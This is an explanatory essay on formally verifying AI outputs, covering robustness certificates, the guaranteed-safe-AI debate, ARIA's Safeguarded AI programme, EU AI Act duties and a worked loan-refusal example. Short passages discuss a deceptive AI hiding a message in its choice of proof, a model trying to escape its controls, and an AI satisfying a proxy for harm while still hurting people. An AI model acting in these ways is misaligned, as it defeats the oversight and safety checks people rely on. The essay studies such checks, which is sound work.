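For many everyday questions, nobody has defined what a correct answer is. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 works relevant to using formal methods in fact-checking. Automated fact-checkers routinely match new claims to ones already checked and write justifications for their verdicts, but neither task has a stated criterion for success.

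A program can check only part of medical advice. It can confirm that a dose is below the legal limit and that the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug. But the best choice of drug depends on an uncertain diagnosis and on how the patient feels about the side effects, and two good doctors might disagree. Advice about changing jobs is even harder to check, because the person may never find out how the alternative would have gone.

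A second model can judge such answers, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge. According to *Position*, even strong learned judges accept wrong answers too often to meet the paper's 1% limit. Human checkers also make mistakes, although *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much of the research on verifying model outputs assumes they don't. A doctor can rely on a program to catch an excessive dose but must judge the rest of the advice without a proof.

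## Whether the verified property is the right one

Suppose a program that checks for excessive doses is given the limit for adults, but the patient is a child. The program can approve a dangerous dose and still correctly prove that the dose is below the limit. A mistranslated refund rule causes the same kind of failure, as does a 90% coverage target that is met overall despite frequent errors on night images. Local robustness can also differ from what people want in several ways.

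### Stable wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

A live robustness check can certify a wrong answer, and some wrong answers are especially easy to certify. Suppose a network has learned to recognise stop signs mainly by their colour and mistakes a red poster for one. Small pixel changes leave the poster red, so they are very unlikely to change the network's answer.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data can get even larger certified radii. At (50, 50), the two-input network has a margin of 100. Its Lipschitz bound is 2, so the certified radius is 50, a hundred times the radius at (0.5, 0.5). But if the sensors only measure values from 0 to 1, a reading of 50 means something is broken, and a range check would catch it. For photographs, nobody can write down exactly which inputs are normal, so developers often train a second model to detect unusual ones, and that model can be wrong too.

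### Changes that should alter the decision

A perturbation set can also be too large. Suppose the two-input network should choose B whenever x2 is below 0.2. A verifier can prove that the network chooses A everywhere within 0.4 of (0.5, 0.5). This set includes (0.5, 0.1), where the network should choose B, so the certificate proves that the network gets that point wrong.

In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change to an input changes the right answer but not the network's answer. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered images slightly so that human labellers gave them different labels, although the classifiers were provably robust to changes of that size. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, and training a network for too large a radius can teach it to ignore differences that change the right answer.

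### Harmless changes outside the set

The same set can be too small in other directions, leaving out changes that don't alter what an image means. Brightening a photograph by one step moved it outside both of LipNeXt's certified radii. Turning a sign by a few degrees changes many pixels near its edges by large amounts, and rain or snow changes the image even more. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe cars misreading a traffic sign after someone modified its digit 3. This kind of attack changes a few pixels a lot, so a set that lets every pixel change a little doesn't cover it.

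### A check that could not fail

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports a certificate that passed even when an attack made the network much less accurate. The study used brain signals recorded from nine people as they imagined one of four movements. For each person, Bindra trained a small network called EEGNet on one recording session and tested it on another. Average accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. An attack that changed each signal by at most 0.25 cut accuracy to 33.7%, yet the certificate passed for all nine people at every attack size.

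That certificate only required the scores to move by at most L × ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound. Every network meets that requirement, however fragile it is, so passing the check is no evidence of robustness. Bindra also ran a margin check, which certified no decisions at any ε above zero, so a live system that used it would have abstained every time. The study shows that people can mistake a true but irrelevant property for a safety guarantee, but it includes no case in which an attack changed a decision the margin check had certified.

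Bindra's tests of signal faults are more informative about what a specification should cover.

| Change to the signal | Accuracy | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong high-beta (fast brain-wave) noise | 27.6% | 71.7% |
| Amplitude halved | 29.8% | 64.2% |
| Channel dropout, severity 0.10 | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| Largest listed time shift | 57.7% | 12.5% |

These tests need validation too. Bindra applied the changes after a step that standardises each signal, but that step would probably cancel a real change in overall amplitude. The second row may therefore describe a fault that no headset could cause.

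### Variation between training seeds

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and retraining can change the result a great deal. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) compares ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that controls the random choices during training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Given up to five minutes per image, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3 of 100 test images per network at ε = 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9. The best and worst networks differed by 83 images.

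Ten networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars varied less, with a standard deviation of up to 11.8 images. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from about 2 to 10 percentage points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while most of the surveyed papers use networks trained for robustness. They also chose values of ε at which the share of certified images was falling steeply, so small differences between networks had large effects on that share. Some of the variation may come from timeouts rather than fragile decisions.

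Le and Cao also tested whether the networks that did best on one half of the images did best on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6% for digits but as low as 31.1% for Mars. Each half had only 50 images and the Mars networks usually differed by only a few points, so chance could explain much of the weaker correlation.

Operators of a live system should repeat the tests after every retraining, because a new network with the same accuracy may abstain far more often.

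### Better perturbation sets

A semantic perturbation set contains the inputs that result from a meaningful change, such as a rotation or dimmer light. Suppose an amplifier multiplies both inputs of the two-input network by the same unknown factor a. For the input (0.5, 0.5), h1 becomes a and h2 stays at 0. The margin is therefore a, so the decision is A for every positive a. A factor of 10 moves each input by 4.5, nine times the largest change for which the decision is stable when the inputs can vary separately. The proof succeeds because the set includes only changes that the amplifier can cause.

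Rotation is harder because each new pixel is a blend of old ones, in proportions that depend on the angle. A verifier can divide a 5-degree range into narrow slices, compute the range of each pixel's brightness within each slice, and check the resulting boxes as usual. Rain on a lens has no simple formula. Researchers can simulate it with an image generator, but the proof then covers only the rain the generator can produce.

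The set of inputs to verify can also come from a physical model of the sensor. Suppose each reading is the true value times a factor between 0.98 and 1.02, plus an error of at most 0.04 in either direction. If the reading is 0.5, the true value is between 0.46/1.02 = 0.451 and 0.54/0.98 = 0.551. A set containing every value within 0.1 of the reading covers this range, unless the sensor is damaged and the model no longer applies.

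The task can determine how much error to allow. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 6 metres of clear floor and continues only when a network estimates at least 7. The network can then overestimate by up to 1 metre without causing a collision, so the property to verify is that it does not overestimate by more than that. The proof would also need a model of how the camera image depends on distance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly suggest defining safety for a whole vehicle, because nobody can define exactly which images contain a pedestrian.

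Developers can check whether a set matches reality by measuring real changes, for example by photographing the same signs on different days. If 300 independently sampled changes all fall inside the set, at least 99% of changes from the same source do, with 95% confidence (0.99^300 is about 0.049). People should also label inputs near the edge of the set to check that the right answer stays the same there. Photographs taken in summer don't show whether the set covers snow, and random samples don't represent an attacker who searches for changes outside the set.

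### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Even a good perturbation set describes only the network's inputs and outputs, while people usually care about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to prove statements about outcomes, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It rests on three premises:

- A world model can describe what the AI's outputs might cause, including how uncertain the predictions are.
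- A safety specification can state exactly which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier can prove that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or can prove a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Together these would give a quantitative guarantee, provided the world model is right. One proposed use is a system that checks DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them and approves only those whose risk of harm is below a set limit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this assurance. Test results are a reliable guide only if inputs in use resemble the test inputs, and they may not if an attacker chooses the inputs in use or the AI can recognise a test.

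### Is an adequate world model possible?

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has an exact symbolic model of the physical world. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, makes a similar objection. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

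Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, responds to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be imprecise if the real outcome is always among the possibilities it allows. Interval bounds are sound for the same reason, even when they are loose. She suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, there is no need to simulate the body.

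This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would need a reliable limit on how each pair of proteins can interact, and it would miss other dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build approximations that are both sound and precise enough to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the guarantee account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most e at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of e. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learned world models with measurable errors, but measurements made in familiar situations may not hold in new ones.

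Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events that might occur, while a planner needs to predict only one and can adjust along the way.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. The effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable AI might find actions that satisfy the substitute and still hurt people. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, which can include a genuine photograph shown out of context.

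Ammann's main reply is to limit the scope. She agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. Her co-author Steve Omohundro narrows the DNA example in a similar way. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine refuses all others. That is far easier to prove, but the board would have to judge the biology correctly without a proof.

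Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. This criticism seems right for chatbots and general-purpose agents. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow guarantees, especially for critical infrastructure, would limit the damage that a dangerous AI could do.

### What the verifier can guarantee

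The verifier is the most plausible part of the proposal in 2026. A small gatekeeper program only has to check each output and a proof the AI supplies. Dickson accepted that AI would help find such proofs, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how capable AI has become. Ammann adds that a proof could show only one solution meets the specification. A deceptive AI could then choose only whether to answer, so it couldn't hide a longer message in its choice of solution.

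Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of 0%, which no physical system has. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replies that the approach requires a known limit on the risk, which need not be zero. This is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, though some advocates had promised more.

Dickson also objects that the buyer of a DNA machine can't easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof. This objection is harder to answer, because cryptographic proofs can link an output to a set of weights but can't be used to inspect a machine.

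Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a backup ready to take over. Hatfield-Dodds replies that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so it makes sense to keep checking the model. His objection does show that the word "guaranteed" can mislead people who overlook this condition.

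### What Safeguarded AI has shown

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed. ARIA originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

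The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the necessary abilities soon, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof, and later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

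Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme focuses first on cybersecurity. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI automates proofs, so the programme also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. How an outsider can confirm that a proof describes the system in use remains an open problem.

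As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists no finished AI system with a guarantee about physical outcomes. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but is still testing its tools with companies. Eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, will try to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

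An earlier US programme, HACMS, gives some reason for optimism about that goal. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. World models are also easiest to write for software, because they mainly have to specify which inputs a program can receive and what an attacker can do. ARIA gives rapid AI progress as the reason for its change of focus, so the change doesn't prove the critics right about world models. But ARIA's programme is due to end in 2027, so it will probably not settle whether similar guarantees are possible for physical and social systems.

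## How certificates fit governance frameworks based on process

Most of the laws and standards that companies using AI face today are process-oriented. They set duties for how people develop, document, test and manage an AI system, but don't require proof about outcomes. A certificate for one decision can be evidence that a company has met some of these duties. The certificate also depends on other duties, because someone has to choose the specification and deal with decisions that fail the check.

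### Voluntary management standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, which include verifying and validating AI systems, monitoring them in use and recording event logs.

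An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows ISO/IEC 42001. This certificate covers how the organisation is managed, so a lender could hold one without having proved anything about any individual loan decision.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate that its system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. If the system abstains when it can't certify a decision and switches to a tested fallback, that would be good evidence that it fails safely. But the organisation chooses what evidence to use and how much risk to tolerate.

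### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people can get credit.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to manage risk continuously while a system is in use. They must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, they must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A provider could include a verification result among those metrics, for example by requiring that at least 95% of test applications provably keep the same decision when the stated income is wrong by up to 1,000 euros.

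Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For human oversight, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it. Deployers must assign competent people to do this. Under Article 17, providers need a written quality management system that covers design, testing, data, incident reporting and responsibilities. Article 72 requires them to keep collecting and analysing data about the system's performance after sale.

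The requirement most closely related to what a certificate proves is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article sets no numerical threshold or perturbation set, and it uses "robustness" differently from verification researchers. It uses the term for resilience to errors and faults, which providers can achieve through measures such as backup or fail-safe plans. It places adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires measures against them "where appropriate". A proof that covers sensor error therefore supports the robustness requirement, while one that covers an attacker's changes supports the cybersecurity requirement.

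*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. It also examines Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Testing is also the usual evidence for high-risk systems. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could include a verifier's results in such a report, but could also complete it without them.

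### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the dates for uses such as lending. For AI in regulated products, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

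| Duty | Article | Mainly on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatic logs | 12 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Design for human oversight | 14 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 15 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Quality management | 17 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight staff, monitoring, keeping logs | 26 | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
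| Monitoring after sale | 72 | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Explaining a decision | 86 | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The duties in the last two rows probably have little effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

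This exemption could discourage verification. If a lender replaced its network with one trained to be easier to verify, the change might count as significant and bring the system under all the postponed duties, which the lender would avoid by keeping the old network.

The technical standards are also late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The first such standard, which covers quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The others are still in development, so providers do not yet have an official way to show that a network is robust enough.

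### Does any framework require a proof?

None of these frameworks requires a mathematical proof about each output. The Act does require a check on each output in one case, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face. Article 14 generally forbids acting on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it using their own judgement, which the Act calls "verification". Article 12 requires the log to record who those people were.

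A newer rule comes close to regulating outputs directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. The Omnibus lists refusal training and output filtering as examples of safeguards. Even if the law required a proof of compliance, it would be hard to write, because no program can tell from an image whether the person in it consented.

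### Standards closer to the mathematics

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard published in 2023, is about formal methods themselves. It describes how to state properties of a network, such as stability within a region of inputs, which methods suit which kinds of network, and how to use them at different stages from design to operation. It doesn't set a value of ε or a share of decisions that must pass, so two companies could both follow it and prove very different things.

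Aviation has gone further, partly because its regulators already accept proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets engineers use formal proof in place of some tests. Neural networks don't fit the main standard well because it calls for engineers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for individual weights.

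The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed what it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance for systems that assist or work with people, EASA asks applicants to show that their data, training process and trained model are adequate. For the trained model, this includes evidence of stability and robustness, and formal methods are one way to provide it. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

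In a 2023 study called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, tried out formal methods on a network that uses sensor readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. Two of the properties to be verified were that small changes in the readings should change the estimate only slightly, and that the estimate should not rise when the signs of wear get worse. Engineers can justify both properties from what they know about how parts wear out, but a rule about pixels is much harder to justify. A version of the problem became a VNN-COMP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues list among those that tools attempted in 2025.

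The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain AI. It was still a draft in late 2025. Although it covers some of the most safety-critical uses of AI, it is a process standard. It sets out the steps and evidence needed for approval and doesn't require a proof for each output in flight.

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, aviation rules determine what evidence is needed. But the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many warehouse robots, into a similar position. New AI requirements under the machinery law are due by August 2028.

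### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each has its own evidence. Suppose a lender claims that small mistakes in an application never lead to a wrongful automatic refusal. The case could rest on five narrower claims:

- Mistakes in stated income and debt payments are nearly always below 1,000 euros.
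- The specification covers every mistake of that size.
- The verifier is sound.
- The program in use is the one that was verified.
- Applications that fail the check go to someone who can change the result.

If reviewers think each of the five claims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%. A machine-checked proof of the verifier could remove nearly all the doubt about the third claim, but the overall chance could still be 4%. A proof therefore helps most where the doubt is greatest, which for many systems will be the choice of specification.

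Developers of frontier models use the same approach under the name "safety case". OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release. It also reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Engineers can test this claim, and might prove parts of it, because it concerns ordinary software. They cannot prove that the model would never try to escape its controls, because nobody has an exact specification for that claim and no verifier works on a network of that size.

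### The argument that good process is enough

A company might object that it already tests and monitors its system carefully, so proofs about single outputs would add nothing. The argument has three premises:

1. The aim of regulation is to keep the risk of harm acceptably low, rather than to make every output correct.
2. Testing, monitoring and correction can keep the risk that low and show that it is.
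3. Once the risk is acceptably low, proofs cost more than they are worth.

The first premise describes the law well, since Article 9 allows some risk to remain. It also makes sense to spend money on process before proofs, because a wrong specification, biased data or a change in who applies can make a certified decision harmful, and people usually discover such problems through testing and monitoring.

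The second premise depends on how rare failures have to be. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests, which a lender can easily run. For large airliners, regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about flight software in 1993.

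Tests can also miss inputs that an attacker would find. A sound robustness certificate covers every input in its perturbation set, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion either, because the chance that the specification is wrong is much higher than that.

The third premise is often true of exact verification. Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses and suggest approximate diagnostic methods elsewhere. Other checks, such as comparing a margin with a stored Lipschitz bound, take almost no computation. Good process is therefore enough for many systems, but having it is a weak reason to skip a fast, relevant check.

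### The argument that proofs are enough

The opposite argument is that nobody needs to regulate how a model was built if a checker approves each output before anyone acts on it:

1. An AI system can cause harm only through its outputs.
2. The checker approves only outputs that meet the specification.
3. No output that meets the specification is harmful.
4. The fallback for rejected outputs is safe.

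If all four premises are true, the system is safe even if its developers trained the model carelessly. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be the best example, because mathematicians could accept it without knowing how the model found it.

The first premise is mostly true if "output" includes everything the system does, but a lender can also cause harm by leaking applicants' data. The second premise has often been false in practice because verifiers have had bugs, but better engineering can fix this.

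The third premise is the hardest to defend, because people have to write the specification, test it against real cases and revise it when conditions change. The fourth also depends on people, because a referral to a loan officer protects nobody if the officer has no time to read the file. Even the Riemann proof needed some process, since experts had to vet the formal statement.

Proofs can change what process should concentrate on, but they don't remove the need for it. If a sound checker covers a property, how the model was trained matters less for that property, while the specification, the checker and the fallback matter more. DO-333 already lets proofs replace some tests of aircraft software. The AI Act has no similar provision, so a lender's supplier would still need full documentation of its training data even if it proved a property of every decision.

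### A loan refusal

The loan example from earlier shows how this works for one decision. The lender's score, in thousands, is:

score = income − payments − 15 × district − 2 × foreign worker

The lender approves applicants with positive scores. This applicant had an income of 30, payments of 20 and a 1 for each of the other two inputs, and scored −7. A formula this simple doesn't need a verifier, but the same checks would work on a small network with these four inputs.

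Suppose the lender runs three checks on every refusal:

| What may change | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income and payments, each by up to 1 | −5 | Proved |
| Foreign-worker status | −5 | Proved |
| Foreign-worker status and district | 10 | Refuted |

The system sends the case to a loan officer because the last check failed. If the lender had run only the first two, the records would show a fully verified refusal.

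The next table shows how the checks could support each legal duty once it applies, and what people would still have to do.

| Duty | What the checks contribute | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Shares of decisions proved, refuted and unsettled | Notice that district can stand in for origin, and decide what risk is acceptable |
| Robustness | Proof that mistakes of up to 1 don't change the refusal | Find out how large real mistakes are |
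| Accuracy | Nothing | Compare predictions with actual repayments |
| Human oversight | A reliable reason to refer a case | Train officers and let them overrule the system |
| Logging | An exact entry that others can recheck | Keep, protect and retrieve the logs |
| Quality management | The same tests for every new version | Assign responsibility and fix faults |
| Monitoring after sale | A warning when more decisions start to fail | Investigate the cause and report serious incidents |
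| Explanation | Proven statements about what would change the result | Choose the relevant ones and put them in plain language |

Accuracy is especially hard to check for refusals, because the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Even good monitoring can therefore miss wrongful refusals. A robustness proof doesn't help, because a network can refuse a good applicant and still give the same answer when the input changes slightly.

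Certificates could also make human oversight worse. An officer who sees "verified" next to a refusal may not look any further, and Article 14 requires the system's design to help overseers remain aware that they may trust it too much. The screen should give the exact result, such as "Mistakes of up to 1,000 euros in income or payments would not change this refusal."

The lender also has duties that no certificate could help with. Under Article 26, it must tell applicants it uses a high-risk system. If it has reason to believe the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. The lender should be able to say who the reviewer is, what triggers a review, and what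 authority the reviewer has.

The lender needs data as well as judgement to decide that district should be allowed to vary. The check can be run without information about the applicant's ethnic origin, but the lender needs some data on ethnic origin to measure how closely district matches it. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process such data to detect bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

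### The record of a verified decision

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list the fields that lending systems should log. *Record keeping*, a practical guide from the appliedAI Institute, suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes users make.

A verified decision needs more than this, because "proved" is meaningless without the property and the network it refers to. VNN-COMP is a useful model. Kaulen and colleagues define each problem by a network, a specification and a time limit, with standard file formats for the first two. Most teams also name the exact version of their tool's source code. For the failed check on the loan refusal, the log could look like this:

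| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Income 30, payments 20, district 1, foreign worker 1 |
| Output | Refused, score −7 |
| Model version | Codes that identify the weights and the program that prepares the inputs |
| Specification | Refused for every combination of district and foreign-worker status; version number and the person who approved it |
| Method | Verifier and its exact version, number format, time limit |
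| Verdict | Refuted |
| Evidence | District 0 and foreign worker 0 give a score of 10 |
| Fallback | Sent to a loan officer, with the time |
| Final decision | The officer's name, decision and reasons |

The record includes the number format because a property proved for real numbers can fail in a program that rounds them. For a proved decision, the evidence field would contain the bound or a proof file that a separate program can check. A timeout should have its own verdict, since an increase in timeouts may mean only that the computer is overloaded.

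An auditor with this record and a copy of the weights could later run a check that the lender never thought of. If the lender had tested only foreign-worker status, the auditor could let the district vary too and find every refusal that would have changed. The six-month minimum retention period may be too short for this, because an applicant might complain a year later. Lenders covered by EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the records that law requires.

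What happens after the fallback is the hardest part to record well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody really exercises. In the loan case, the log should show whether the officer saw and considered the counterexample, which a record showing only "refused" twice would not do.

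### The right to an explanation

The applicant may also want to know why the lender refused. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

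Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give this right, and for loans other laws often do. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, describes Article 86 as overshadowed by a similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. New consumer credit rules, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, also let consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when an automated system helps to assess their creditworthiness.

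The main ruling on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula or a description of every calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

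Verifiers can produce and check statements of this kind. For the loan applicant, two are true:

- With an income above 37,000 euros and nothing else changed, the lender would have approved the loan.
- With the same income but an address outside the district, the lender would also have approved it.

If a lender gave only the first statement, a verifier could prove it true, but the lender would be hiding the factor that lowered the score by 15 points. This would probably not satisfy the court's requirement to explain the principles actually applied, or Article 86's requirement to give the main elements.

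A formal explanation makes this kind of omission harder. Suppose income and payments can each vary by up to 4, and district and foreign-worker status can take either value. Fixing district and payments guarantees a refusal, because the highest possible score is then −1. Fixing district and income also guarantees a refusal. Changing the district alone raises the score to 8, so a lender required to give a complete formal explanation would have to mention it.

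Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company can't withhold information on that ground alone. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced the score from the applicant's data. The applicant would still need someone to explain the score in ordinary language.

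Sending a case to a loan officer can change which right applies. The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, although the court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. If the officer confirms the refusal after a real review, the applicant may have to rely on the consumer credit rules, or on Article 86 once it takes full effect. The explanation should then include the officer's reasons, which the verifier's results don't cover.
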